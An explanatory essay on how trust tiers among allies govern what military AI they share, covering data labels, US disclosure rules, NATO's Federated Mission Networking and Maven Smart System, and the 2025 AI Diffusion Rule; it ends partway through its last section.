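# How trust between allied nations decides what military AI they share

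## What allies share when they share military AI

Allied governments share military artificial intelligence (AI) in several forms, from agreed message formats to trained models, and what they offer varies by ally. Lin-Greenberg pointed out in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that armed forces use AI far more often for jobs such as finding objects in satellite images than for autonomous weapons. Since then, governments have also begun to treat the general-purpose models of a few American companies as matters of national security.

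A trust tier is a group of partners entitled to the same depth of sharing, whether a written rule defines the tier or it exists only in practice. The best-known example is the Five Eyes, which consists of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their intelligence cooperation dates to a 1946 British-American agreement to exchange even raw intercepted signals "continuously, currently, and without request".

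Unlike a rifle, an AI system can be shared in parts. A supplier can give an ally the system's outputs, the evidence that it works, the data behind it or the working model, and withhold the rest.

### One sonar classifier, six levels

Suppose a navy has built a classifier, a program that marks submarine sounds in recordings from underwater microphones. Its engineers collected thousands of recordings, analysts labelled each one, and a training process adjusted millions of numbers, called model weights, until the program's answers matched the labels. An allied navy that patrols the same sea asks for help, and the first navy can respond at any of six levels. They are ordered roughly from shallow to deep sharing, but the order is unofficial and only meant for comparison.

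*Interface compatibility* requires the supplier to reveal the least. The two navies agree on the layout of a message about a suspected submarine, with one field for the position and another for the degree of confidence, but each keeps its software and models to itself. The partner's screens can then display any reports the supplier sends. A spy who stole the format would learn almost nothing. NATO's machine-readable data labels belong at this level.

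When the supplier shares only *outputs*, the partner receives reports that give a probable submarine's position and the time it was detected. The partner can send a helicopter, but it cannot find out why the classifier flagged that sound. Over months, the partner can learn from the reports which submarines the supplier can hear and at what range, and from the gaps which ones it cannot. If the supplier also lets the partner submit its own recordings and returns the results, the partner could eventually collect enough of them to train a passable imitation of the classifier.

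*Assurance data* is evidence that the system works well enough for a stated use. Suppose that in tests the classifier caught nine in ten diesel submarines in deep water but four in ten in a shallow strait full of ferries. A partner could use those figures to judge when to believe a report, but an enemy could use them to choose the strait. The ladder is therefore not strict, and a supplier may well be more willing to share a working copy of a system than the list of its failures. American policy leans that way. Under the Department of Defense's *Disclosure of Classified Military Information to Foreign Governments and International Organizations* (1992), a directive still in use, officials withhold details of a weapon's vulnerability to countermeasures until the sale or loan has gone through.

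*Training data* means the recordings and their labels. The partner can use them to build its own classifier, tuned to its own microphones. Governments usually limit the risk of sharing by passing on only finished intelligence, meaning briefings and reports that leave out technical detail about the source. But training an AI system requires raw files in bulk. Lin-Greenberg argues that the technical details attached to such files can expose the precise capabilities and shortcomings of the equipment that collected them. In the sonar case, they might reveal where the microphones lay and how faint a sound they could pick up.

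Whoever holds the *model*, meaning its weights, can run the classifier without asking anyone, copy it, and retrain it on new sounds. The holder can also privately test huge numbers of artificial propeller noises on it until one evades detection. A supplier that regrets sharing the model cannot be sure of getting every copy back, because it cannot know how many exist.

In *joint model integration*, the two navies train, combine or retrain a model together and run it on each other's ships. Each navy gains from the other's knowledge of waters it knows less well, but also takes on the other's mistakes, including any that an enemy has planted. Researchers have shown that corrupted training data can make a road-sign classifier misclassify stop signs as speed limit signs. Lin-Greenberg expects a rival to try the same on an alliance by attacking the member that guards its data least. The flaw would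 then spread to every member that trains on the shared data.

### Holding a system without controlling it

None of the six levels determines who controls the system, meaning who may authorise its use and who may alter, update, restrict or withdraw it. A partner may have a working classifier on every frigate and still lack the power to change it.

A supplier can share military AI in more than one way. When the Department of Defense delegates release decisions to a lower command, its letter can specify which forms of software may be released and restrict some items to finished, tested assemblies. For a sonar classifier, that could mean a sealed unit that works until the enemy fits quieter propellers, after which the partner has to wait for the supplier's next update. The supplier can also host the software itself and let allies log in. The U.S. Army's *cARMY, a critical staple in allied interoperability*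 describes an American-hosted environment in which countries that cannot join the usual coalition network could still use the software that directs artillery fire. The senior fire support coordinator sets each country's level of access. This arrangement is useful to allies, but they keep their access only as long as the host agrees.

A supplier that hands over a model's weights may keep every legal right to forbid the recipient to change them or pass them on, but it loses the practical means of enforcing those rights.

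### Security, technical and political trust

Trust between allies takes several forms, and a country can trust a partner in one way but not another. Security trust is confidence that a partner will protect what it receives from leaks and not pass it on to others. Technical trust is confidence that the partner's systems and test results are sound. Political trust is confidence that the partner's aims will stay compatible with the country's own, and that it won't misuse what it receives or cut off what it supplies.

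One of the navy's allies might guard secrets well and have the same goals, but label its recordings carelessly. The supplier could safely give that ally the classifier but would be unwise to train on its data. Another ally might have the best sonar laboratory in the region, but a network that a hostile intelligence service has already entered. Although its engineers are skilled, that ally should probably get reports but not the model's weights.

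Real cases involve more than one kind of doubt. Lin-Greenberg recounts that during the Vietnam War, American officials withheld intelligence from South Vietnam for both security and political reasons. They worried that communist sympathisers in its services might pass the material on, and that it would show Washington planning operations at odds with Saigon's priorities. He adds that Turkey may have taken intelligence that allies shared to fight Islamic State and used it against Kurdish forces in northern Syria.

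Political trust can fail even inside the Five Eyes. According to the Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated*, Britain and Canada reportedly stopped sharing intelligence on drug boats in the Caribbean late in 2025 because they believed that American strikes on the boats violated international law. They objected to the strikes, not to Washington's ability to keep a secret. The episode also shows that smaller suppliers make these judgements too, sometimes about the United States.

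Allies also face obstacles other than a lack of trust. In *Overcoming Barriers to Working with Highly Capable Allies and Partners*, a study by the research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, Moroney, Pezard and colleagues (2023) sorted the barriers into seven types: budgetary, regulatory, bureaucratic, cultural, political, technical and strategic. Several of these would slow down even partners who trusted each other completely. The researchers also found that allies often disagree about what counts as sensitive in cyber work, so one side may classify what the other treats as open. They had only eleven case studies and call the work exploratory, so their list is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of which barrier matters most.

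### Markings, agreements and licences

Governments write these judgements into rules, and the American rules matter most because so many allies depend on American systems. The process begins when an official with the proper authority decides that information needs protection and classifies it as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. Under the *Policy Manual 1-52* (2021) of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, the government must own or control the information, and the information must fall into a listed category. The categories include weapons systems and foreign government information, so an ally's recordings can qualify for protection in their own right.

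A document's classification level shows how sensitive it is, and a release marking shows who may see it. NOFORN means not releasable to foreign nationals. "Secret//Releasable" marks secret material that approved partners may read. Australia has its own restrictive marking, Australian Eyes Only. People can shut out an ally by applying a marking out of habit as much as by deciding to. In *Interoperability* (2020), Fogg, Heritage and colleagues, four officers from the American, Australian, French and British armies, complained that the US Army ran its operations mainly on a secret national network and so struggled to share even logistics data at the releasable level. Engineers who build an AI classifier on such a network may make it unavailable to an ally before anyone has considered whether the ally should have it.

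Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information to a third party without the supplier's consent. Under the Department of Defense's version, the recipient needs prior written permission even to acknowledge to a third country that it has the information. The department also forbids its officials to disclose combined information unless all the parties agree. If three navies train one classifier on their pooled recordings, the classifier looks very much like combined information, and any one of them could then block its release to a fourth navy.

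It is less clear how the 1992 directive applies to weights. The directive separates equipment already in service from research data and production know-how. A buyer of equipment gets what it needs for operation, maintenance and training, but officials must withhold the know-how. Weights fit both categories, because they are the working part of the system in service and they also give a competent engineer much of the knowledge needed to build the next one.

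Before any release, American officials apply five tests. The recipient's aims must be compatible with those of the United States. A leak must not pose an unreasonable risk to the American technical lead. The recipient must protect the information about as well as the United States does, the United States must gain at least as much as it gives, and the release must cover no more than its purpose requires. These tests cover political and security trust separately but leave out technical trust. That omission makes sense for rules about what leaves the country, but the tests don't help an official decide whether to let an ally's data in.

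A partner usually shows that it intends to protect secrets by signing a general security agreement. In it, the partner promises to give the information equivalent protection, use cleared personnel, report any leak promptly and accept visits from the other side's security experts. Officials judge its ability to protect secrets from embassy assessments, CIA risk assessments, survey visits and its past record. The United States sometimes makes exceptions, even for countries that are not allies, according to *Sharing Classified Info with Foreign Governments* (Aftergood, 2017). In actual or imminent hostilities, a senior American commander may disclose information up to Top Secret to an allied force taking part in the fighting, and report the disclosure afterwards.

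At a meeting with several foreign delegations, American officials may share classified information only up to the level that every nation present is allowed to receive. Including a less trusted nation therefore limits what the others can be told, which explains much of why deep sharing happens in small groups.

A company that wants to send a weapon, its technical data or its military software abroad also needs its government's permission, even if the material is unclassified. In the United States, this usually means an export licence from the State Department under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations. The licence covers a stated item and recipient, and passing the item on to anyone else needs new approval. Sending a file of an AI model's controlled weights to an engineer in another country can count as an export, just as shipping a torpedo does. Australia and Britain are now exempt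 from many of these licences under AUKUS, their security partnership with the United States.

### What the US Army's scale leaves out

Armies already have a way to grade how closely allies can work together. The U.S. Army's *The Army in Multinational Operations* (2024), a field manual, sets out four levels of interoperability:

| Level | Name | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not interoperable | The partner's units operate independently and connect with the Army only at the next higher headquarters |
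| 1 | Deconflicted | The forces can coexist but do not interact |
| 2 | Compatible | The forces work in the same area towards a common goal, with similar or complementary procedures |
| 3 | Integrated | The partner joins on arrival, sets up shared networks routinely and can fight as part of an American formation |

Climbing this scale has a price. Fogg and colleagues write that interoperability requires nations to spend money, take risks and cede some sovereignty.

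For AI, the scale measures only one of the things that matter. It grades how well forces act together but does not measure what allies have given each other. A partner's frigate could be at level 3, connected to the American network and reading every submarine report, without having any of the recordings, test results or model weights. Another navy could have the full model in a laboratory at home and still rate as level 0 because it has never exercised with the Americans.

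The scale also does not measure whether the shared answer is right. Two integrated ships will act on the same false detection, and do so faster than two that merely coexist. The scale does not account for change either. A standard for refuelling equipment can hold for decades, but a navy can retrain its classifier overnight, and the test results its ally relied on then describe a model no longer in use.

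The manual's claim that "technical dimension solutions are easy with enough trust and resources" is plausible for radios but much less so for a neural network whose builders often cannot explain why it flagged a particular sound.

### Which risk is greater

Lin-Greenberg's 2020 article argues that AI makes alliances harder to run. He begins with burden-sharing, which will be uneven because some allies will lack the money or engineers for military AI, or their voters will object to it. In one survey, 74 per cent of South Koreans and 72 per cent of Germans opposed lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 52 per cent of Americans. He compares this with the Kosovo air campaign of 1999, when many NATO members had few precision-guided bombs and a few allies did most of the work. He argues that interoperability also suffers, because allies need each other's data but have reasons to withhold it.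 The data they do share arrives in incompatible formats, or an enemy may have altered it.

Lin-Greenberg's most original argument is that AI shortens the time for decisions, which allies make slowly because they have to bargain. NATO faced a similar problem during the Cold War. Before 1978 its analysts expected about 30 days' warning of a Soviet attack, which left leaders a week to choose a response. Eastern modernisation cut the warning to 14 days and the week to four days, and NATO gave its senior commanders more authority to act without waiting. Doing the same for AI would save time, but it could let a junior officer use force in a way that some allied government never wanted. Commanders from different countries may also differ in how much they trust AI. Lin-Greenberg cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of Japanese, 25 per cent of American and 43 per cent of Turkish respondents said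 they trusted it. The survey is weak evidence about commanders because it measured public feeling about AI in general, and a naval officer with a year's test results for one sonar classifier has much better grounds for an opinion.

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, in effect replied in its 2024 study of allies and partners that failing to integrate with them is the greater risk. Lin-Greenberg's position is closer to the board's than it looks, since he thinks the obstacles can be overcome, recommends formal agreements and common standards, and warns that allies who fail to cooperate early may be ill-prepared for war. They disagree about whether officials should have to justify each release, which will lead them to count the harm from a leak, or each refusal, which will make them count the harm from allies fighting with separate and unequal systems.

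American procedure makes it easier to refuse a release than to approve one. GAO's *Technology Release and Foreign Disclosure* (2026), an audit by the investigative arm of Congress, found that no single office is in charge of the process and that any one of the relevant reviewers can stop a request by refusing it. Officials also have an incentive to refuse, since a leak can be dated and blamed on someone, while the harm from not sharing may appear only in a war. This gives the Board's complaint some force, but State Department officials told GAO that speeding up the reviews is potentially dangerous because it is hard to do without damaging their integrity. The pace depends on political will as well as the difficulty of the question. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, officials finished in weeks some reviews that would normally have taken a year.

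### Why the tiers are mostly invisible

The United States keeps something like a list of which ally stands in which tier. The levels and categories of information it will disclose vary by nation under its National Disclosure Policy, which the Department of Defense gives only to officials with a need to know. GAO found that even some of the officers who handle release requests cannot open all the relevant policies, and that a partner may wait without explanation because the reason for the delay is classified above the level of the officer handling its case.

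Most decisions do not rely on a published rule. About 7,000 arms sales cases go through release review each year, and one official estimated that more than 70 per cent pass because they continue earlier sales. A tier is therefore largely a set of precedents. By May 2026 the Pentagon had completed 26 of 33 planned reforms of the process and was considering a common database of past decisions, though access would still depend on clearance.

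Independent reviews are also hard to access. In February 2026 the Department of War Office of Inspector General listed its *Evaluation of the U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's Intelligence Sharing with Coalition Partners* (2026) on its website, noting that the report is classified and that no redacted version is available. RAND has also not released the volume containing its eleven case studies to the general public.

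The partners themselves may not know how much the United States is willing to share with them. American policy is to avoid giving a foreign government a false impression that the United States is ready to share, so officials make no offer before they have approval and, where practical, remove references to documents that the recipient is not allowed to have. Outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a licence exemption in a published regulation, the wording of an agreement, or the list of countries that took part in a trial. They can often infer from this evidence that one ally gets more than another, but they can usually only guess how much more.

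## NATO: common interfaces and data labels for 32 members

Anything NATO gives to all 32 members is only as safe as the least careful of them keeps it. The alliance therefore shares mostly at the shallowest level, through common formats that let national systems exchange messages. It publishes many of these standards, so outsiders can follow them far more easily than American release decisions. In 2025 NATO also bought an American AI platform, the Maven Smart System, for its own headquarters. Members disagree much more about that purchase than about message formats.

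### Federated Mission Networking

Allied contingents in Afghanistan brought national networks that could not readily exchange data, and from 2010 they linked these networks through a shared Afghanistan Mission Network. Federated Mission Networking (FMN) is NATO's way of linking networks before an operation instead of during one. "Federated" means that each country keeps and runs its own network. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Federated Mission Networking*, a country that joins becomes an affiliate and commits to keeping its systems secure and compliant with the common standards, so that its forces can join a mission at short notice.

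NATO issues the technical specification in successive versions called spirals. *Technology and Trust* (Posey and Stenzel, 2024) explains that each spiral sets the degree of interoperability that systems should reach in a given period. National engineers build or buy equipment that meets the specification, then test it against other countries' equipment. When an operation or exercise begins, the participants connect their systems into a mission network, which they dismantle afterwards. In a fact sheet, NATO Allied Command Transformation (2023) promises that affiliates keep command and control of their own assets throughout.

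Countries can take part in a mission network in four ways. Some bring a complete network with all the essential services. Others bring a network that lacks some of those services and borrow the rest. A "hosted user" brings no infrastructure and works on someone else's. The last category, "other entities", covers organisations that stay outside the network and its rules. The categories depend on the equipment a country brings rather than how much its allies trust it, so a hosted user may be a thoroughly trusted ally with a small army.

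All 32 members may become affiliates, as may countries outside the alliance. Sweden helped test systems for the Afghan network from the start, although it joined NATO only in 2024. Allied Command Transformation's description gives no count of affiliates, so 32 is the number of eligible members, not the number that have joined.

The main testing venue is CWIX, a yearly NATO interoperability exercise that Posey and Stenzel describe as a testbed built around the requirements in the spirals. CWIX therefore tests whether systems conform to those requirements, for example whether one country's system can send the position of an aircraft in a form that another country's system reads correctly. The two officers give no pass rates. They make the modest claim that FMN, a programme about a decade old, is proving that technical interoperability can happen.

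Progress is slow partly because there is so much to agree on. Posey and Stenzel counted 1,149 agreements on the website of NATO's standardisation office. In a requirements document for its command networks, NATO (2025) treats failure to comply with the spirals as a shortfall that weakens its ability to command assigned forces, so it evidently still expects some systems not to comply.

FMN lets AI systems exchange results, but it does not make those results comparable. Suppose a German classifier and a Greek one each identify a tank with 80 per cent confidence. Both messages arrive in the right format and appear on the same map. If the German classifier is right eight times in ten at that confidence level and the Greek one only five times in ten, the officer looking at the map cannot see the difference. NATO's work on certifying responsible AI deals with part of that problem.

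### Writing a label and binding it to a file

A common format also doesn't stop the wrong person from reading a message. On paper, an officer saw "Secret" at the top of a page and decided whom to show it to. Computers can make that decision only if software can read the marking. NATO standardisation agreement (STANAG) 4774 defines a label that software can read, and STANAG 4778 defines how to attach it to the data. NATO includes both in its profile for the fifth FMN spiral.

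The first step is to write the label. The developer guide *STANAG 4774 / 4778 Classification Labels* describes three main fields. The policy identifier shows whose rules apply, such as NATO's or one member's. The classification field gives the level of secrecy. The category field holds further restrictions, such as which countries may receive the data. An analyst can choose the values from a menu, and software then writes them as XML, a text format that stores each value in a named field. NATO's catalogue of security products includes tools for this, such as *SDoT Labelling Service 2*.

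Next, the software binds the label to the file. NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017) covers bindings of various types and strengths. A weak binding may only put the label and the image in the same package, while a strong one adds a digital signature. To create the signature, the software computes a short fingerprint from the image and the label together and signs it with a secret key. If anyone changes a pixel, or replaces "Secret" with "Unclassified", the fingerprint no longer matches the signature. The signature exposes tampering, but it can't stop someone from photographing the screen.

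The last step happens when a person asks for the file or a gateway between two networks has to pass it on. The software checks the signature, reads the label and looks up the person's attributes, such as nationality, clearance and role. It then compares the label with those attributes under the relevant policy and grants or refuses access. Engineers call this attribute-based access control. Isode (2023), a software vendor, expects NATO to make its confidentiality labels mandatory and reports results from label tests at CWIX.

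This method still relies on trust between governments. The gateway can compare an officer's nationality and clearance with a file's label in milliseconds, but it has to get both from the country that employs the officer. If that country clears people carelessly or lets a spy into its user directory, the software will make the correct comparison and still release the file to the wrong person.

### One drone image and two officers

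Suppose a Dutch drone photographs four missile launchers beside a bridge. A Dutch analyst labels the image under NATO's policy as NATO Secret, releasable to the Netherlands, Norway and Britain. Nobody may use the image to choose targets, so the analyst adds a "not for targeting" tag. The software signs the image together with its label.

A Norwegian intelligence analyst at a NATO headquarters opens a map of the area. The system displays the image on the map after confirming that the signature is valid, that the analyst holds a NATO Secret clearance, that Norway is on the list and that the analyst's job is to assess enemy forces.

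A Portuguese officer in the same building has the same clearance but works on the targeting staff. Portugal is not on the list, so the officer's map shows no image. The Dutch could still write a report that four launchers were near the bridge, give it a less restrictive label and send it to Portugal. Portugal would then get an output without seeing the picture or whatever it reveals about the drone's camera.

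If the Dutch later add Portugal to the list, their software has to write a new label and sign the file again. The Portuguese officer can then open the image in a general intelligence display, but it still won't appear in the targeting software because the tag excludes that use.

NATO already uses a tag of this last kind in its Maven Smart System. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven task force, described it in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. If a country supplies a commercial image that is not for targeting, NATO staff can tag it so that it never appears in the targeting workflow. Lubecke contrasts this with a "walled garden", a database in which anyone who gets in can read everything.

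An automatic check can also protect a supplier from honest mistakes better than paper rules do. An officer may forget a condition that another government attached to an image weeks earlier. But the check helps only if the supplier wrote the label correctly, and it doesn't make members share more than they want to. Posey and Stenzel accept that some information will stay behind "gates" because of national restrictions, even where that makes operations less effective.

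### What training does to a label

The two standards bind a label to a data object, such as an image or a report. Training a model on ten thousand labelled images produces a different object, a file of weights. Each image slightly changes many of the weights, so no part of the file corresponds to the Dutch picture of the bridge. The Dutch label does not carry over automatically, so somebody has to decide what a new label for the weights should contain and write it.

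The cautious rule would be to share a model only with countries allowed to see every image used to train it. Suppose the Netherlands trains a classifier on three batches of images. The first is releasable to the Netherlands, Norway and Britain, the second to the Netherlands, Norway and Poland, and the third to the Netherlands, Britain and Poland. Each ally may see two of the batches, but only the Netherlands may see all three, so it could not share the model with any of them. With 32 members marking data according to their own habits, a model trained on everyone's data might have no lawful recipient.

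A looser rule would treat the weights as a new product and give them a new label. Recipients might then learn information that the original labels were meant to protect, since models sometimes memorise parts of their training data. Restrictions on use are even harder to apply to models. If a country supplies images on condition that nobody uses them for targeting, it is unclear whether a detector trained on them may help to find targets. The image's label doesn't resolve this, because it governs who opens the image and in which program.

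The engineers could instead check the labels before training and leave out any image that a future recipient may not see. They would need a list of the images they used so they could retrain the model if a country withdrew its data. Excluding images would comply with the labels but leave less training data. The AUKUS countries, which do exchange and retrain models, have only three sets of national rules to reconcile.

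Labels work better when a language model searches documents than when it trains on them. The software can check each document's label against the user's rights before the model reads it, and withhold anything the user is not allowed to see. Lubecke appears to have this arrangement in mind when he argues that NATO needs such controls before it can make full use of AI. The model's answer would still need its own label, as strict as the strictest label on the documents it used.

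### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System combines data from many military systems into one picture and uses AI to help officers interpret it. Startmag's *NATO embraces Palantir to monitor Russia*, which draws on a report in *The Times*, reports that the platform would alert officers if, for example, Russia moved soldiers of its 76th Air Assault Division towards Estonia. It can also identify military targets and weak spots in defence plans.

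The Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the American data company Palantir took over soon afterwards, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, completed its purchase of a NATO version on 25 March 2025, according to its announcement, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). It bought the system for Allied Command Operations, which runs the alliance's military operations.

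Rozouvan reported in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that NATO took only six months to buy the system and invited no rival bids. An official told her that the alliance would demonstrate Maven at CWIX in 2025 but would not formally test it there, for technical reasons. NATO expected to have Maven in use that May, so it was ready to put its most ambitious AI platform into service without the test it uses for ordinary national systems.

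The task force's officers defend this pace. Lubecke told AFCEA that FMN had spent a decade making "incremental, really hard progress", while his team reaches milestones in days or weeks. He has an interest in the comparison, and the tasks differ because the task force installs one product in headquarters that NATO controls, whereas FMN has to persuade dozens of governments to change equipment they own.

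By 22 June 2026 the Maven Smart System had reached what NATO calls full technical operational capability. NATO's security board has also approved it for the alliance's classified network, according to NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). More than 10,000 people now use it. NATO staff run it on NATO's own servers, and an eight-person task force led by two US Army officers directs its development. AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* reports that Colonel Arnel David, the task force's director, said in a June speech that 15 systems were connected.

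These figures show how widely the system has spread, but they are only weak evidence that it improves decisions. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, NATO tried it for automated scripting and for generating the opposing force's moves, which helps people who run exercises but is very different from using it in war. American forces reportedly used their own version to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, which shows speed but not how many of the targets were the right ones. After NATO had installed the system at two headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands, Janes quoted Vice Admiral Morley as saying that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us".

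### What members receive, and who has bought their own

Member governments receive the NATO system's outputs. Their officers at a connected headquarters can see the combined picture, flagged movements and suggested targets, subject to the data labels. In return, members let some of their own data into the platform, with whatever restrictions they choose. David says Palantir's engineers provide the software and "system models", while military users build applications on top. Neither he nor NATO's announcements describe giving those models to the 32 governments.

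The language models are a partial exception. The platform can run models from various companies, including the French firm Mistral and the American firm Meta, which have both published the weights of some of their models. A member could download those weights without NATO's help, but it would still lack the links to other military systems and the software that organises their data, which make up most of what NATO bought.

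A member that wants to run Maven itself has to buy it, as Poland did on 27 November 2026. Großwald's *Poland Signs a Five-Year Contract With Palantir for the Maven Smart System* (2026) puts the price at about $300 million over five years. Poland will call its system Saturn. The defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, said that the armed forces would have exclusive possession of all the keys, servers and information, that the system would record every log-in, and that military counterintelligence had vetted the deal. Those terms give Poland much more control over its data than it gets as one of many users at a NATO headquarters, but they do not by themselves give it the skill to rewrite the software.

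The number of other members that have adopted Maven is unclear. In 2025 a representative of NATO's operational headquarters told Rozouvan that the system was "active and proven across nine different NATO nations", but Rozouvan does not name them, and some may only host American commands that use it. Euronews (2026) reports that Britain has a three-year, £240 million Palantir contract for military decision-making that is supposed to work with NATO systems. Startmag also lists the Netherlands and Sweden as Palantir users. Palantir sells several products, so these three countries may not use Maven.

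### Dependence on one American supplier

The objection to Maven is mainly about political trust. Chatham House's *For NATO’s collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) makes the general argument that European forces depend on infrastructure controlled by a country with unpredictable politics, whose laws and commercial rules may not suit European interests. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) pointed out that NATO announced the Maven purchase during disputes with Washington over tariffs and Ukraine.

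Some large members have refused to follow NATO in using Palantir. According to The Wald Brief's *Can Europe Escape Palantir?*, the head of Germany's military cyber command confirmed in April 2026 that the country's armed forces would not use Palantir. France is developing its own system, Arcadia, and tested it during a NATO exercise in June. The deputy chief of its army staff asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look elsewhere. The Netherlands, which already uses some Palantir products, plans to move to European software within two years.

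NATO says it controls the system even though an American company made it. David told AFCEA that NATO owns all the data, keeps it on its own servers in its own data centre, and controls every software revision and update. He called this "full sovereignty". Palantir's deployment strategist, Fiona Bradley, said the alliance also owns the software. It is unclear whether this means NATO may alter Palantir's code or only that it possesses the copy it runs.

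David's answer deals well with the fears that Palantir might read the data or switch the system off remotely. It is less convincing about what would happen in the years after a quarrel. NATO may control when it installs an update, but Palantir has to write that update, and Washington can restrict exports of American military software. A system that stopped receiving updates would keep running, but its connections to other systems and its defences against hackers would go out of date. David runs the programme and Bradley works for the supplier, so an independent account of the contract would be more useful than assurances from either of them.

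Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads Allied Command Transformation, told Politico in May 2026 that NATO bought an off-the-shelf product because that was the fastest way to meet an urgent need, and that Palantir had "no real competitor", according to The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir's War AI, NATO Says*. He thinks Europe's realistic short-term goal is control over its data and intellectual property, with full technological independence further off. The Wald Brief adds that he proposes limiting the risk by pushing companies towards interoperable systems, so that NATO countries can change suppliers. The proposal is sound, but if he is right that Palantir has no real competitor, it offers little protection until one emerges.

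That may not last long. Siebold, Loeve and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters in November, in *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, that European defence ministries were turning to other suppliers. InternetUA's *Європа шукає альтернативи американському військовому софту Palantir* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the article, gives details from an unnamed source. Germany has drawn up a shortlist without Palantir. None of the candidates matches Palantir's software, but German officials expect them to meet about 80 per cent of the military's needs within a year and to leave Germany in control of its data. France hopes to have a working version of Arcadia by mid-2027.

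FMN means that countries lose less by refusing. A country that rejects Maven can still send tracks and labelled images to NATO from its own software, if that software meets the common standards. It would lose some speed and convenience but stay in the network. Members that don't trust the same supplier can therefore keep working together, though less closely than members that share a platform.

### Delay and overclassification

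Common standards have not yet made sharing fast. Air University's *Converging Allies and Partner Data into the DAF Data Fabric* summarises a 2025 thesis by Major Costinel-Viorel Dobre of the Romanian air force on how the US Air Force works with NATO in space and cyberspace. Dobre attributes delays of 24 to 48 hours in vital communications and responses to cyber incidents to obsolete data-sharing protocols and overclassification, including overuse of the American NOFORN marking. He recommends enforcing compliance with FMN and adopting secure tools that share data in real time.

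Dobre also reports that a Five Eyes system called Torch has cut delays in exchanging classified information by up to 50 to 60 per cent. The result is plausible, because five countries that have shared intelligence since the 1940s would be expected to do better than 32. But it cannot show how much of the gain comes from their mutual trust rather than a better tool. The figures are also uncertain because they come from one 66-page thesis, the summary doesn't explain how Dobre measured the delays, and "up to" describes the best case.

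Even so, delays that long would matter a great deal for AI. A classifier can find the four launchers beside the bridge within seconds, and their crews can drive them away within minutes. If an allied headquarters receives the image a day later, a faster classifier would not help it, and even halving the delay would not help much.

Machine-readable labels should remove the delay caused by officers checking markings by hand and moving files between networks, but they won't correct markings that are too strict. If an image is needlessly labeled NOFORN, the software will block all 31 allies from seeing it.

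## Foreign access to American frontier models, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2026 the American government barred all foreign nationals, including citizens of its closest allies, from using two frontier models that the American company Anthropic had released three days earlier. The ban was roughly equivalent to marking a report NOFORN, which prohibits sharing it with foreign nationals. Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

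In January 2025, Washington set out a written plan that sorted countries into three groups and specified what access each could have to frontier models. It dropped the plan four months later, before anyone had to comply, and by June 2026 had not replaced it with another list of trusted countries. Officials had to decide within days, in letters and at a summit dinner, whom to exempt.

### The three groups of the AI Diffusion Rule

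The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security licenses exports of civilian goods with military uses. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register five days before President Biden left office. The rule required a licence to send any country advanced AI chips or the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights.

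The Bureau then relaxed the requirement to different degrees for three groups of destinations. Lawyers soon called these groups tiers, but in the Federal Register the Bureau identified them only by their place in the regulations.

| Group in the Federal Register | Who was in it | Advanced AI chips | Most advanced closed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5 to part 740 | The United States and 18 allies | No licence if the buyer promises not to pass them outside the group | No licence if the recipient meets security requirements |
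| All other destinations | Most of the world | Licences up to a national quota | Presumption of denial |
| Country Group D:5 and Macau | Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

Twelve of the 18 allies were in Europe: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. The others were Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent diversion, its term for technology ending up with the wrong users. Each place also needed an "ecosystem" that would encourage companies to use advanced AI for the common security interests of the United States and its allies. Eligibility depended on a company's ownership as well as its location, so the London branch of a Chinese company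 did not qualify.

For the middle group, the Bureau rationed chips by total processing performance, a measure of computing power that officials can add up across a shipment. A buyer could import 26.9 million units a year without a licence, far too few to train a frontier model. Beyond that, officials would normally grant licences until the country's total reached 790 million units, the quota for 2025 to 2027. The quota could double if the country's government gave Washington satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

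A company that owned data centres could avoid the national quota by submitting to American checks on its security, staff and suppliers. It would then have its own limit in each country, rising from 633 million units in early 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027, more than six times the standard quota for the entire country. The Bureau set these limits to keep such companies about 12 months behind the computing power needed for the most advanced models. A country in the middle group could therefore host large data centres if the Americans approved of their security, but not ones powerful enough for the most advanced models.

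The threshold for controlling a model's weights was 10^26 computational operations in training. The Bureau treated the number of operations as a reasonable proxy for a model's ability and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. Companies already stored weaker models all over the world, so controlling those would have achieved little. Above the threshold, officials would presume against granting a licence outside the top group because a single leak could be impossible to reverse.

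The rule did not cover published weights. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best published model, since a thief would have no reason to steal them. Companies from the United States and the 18 allies did not need a licence to let their own foreign employees work with controlled weights.

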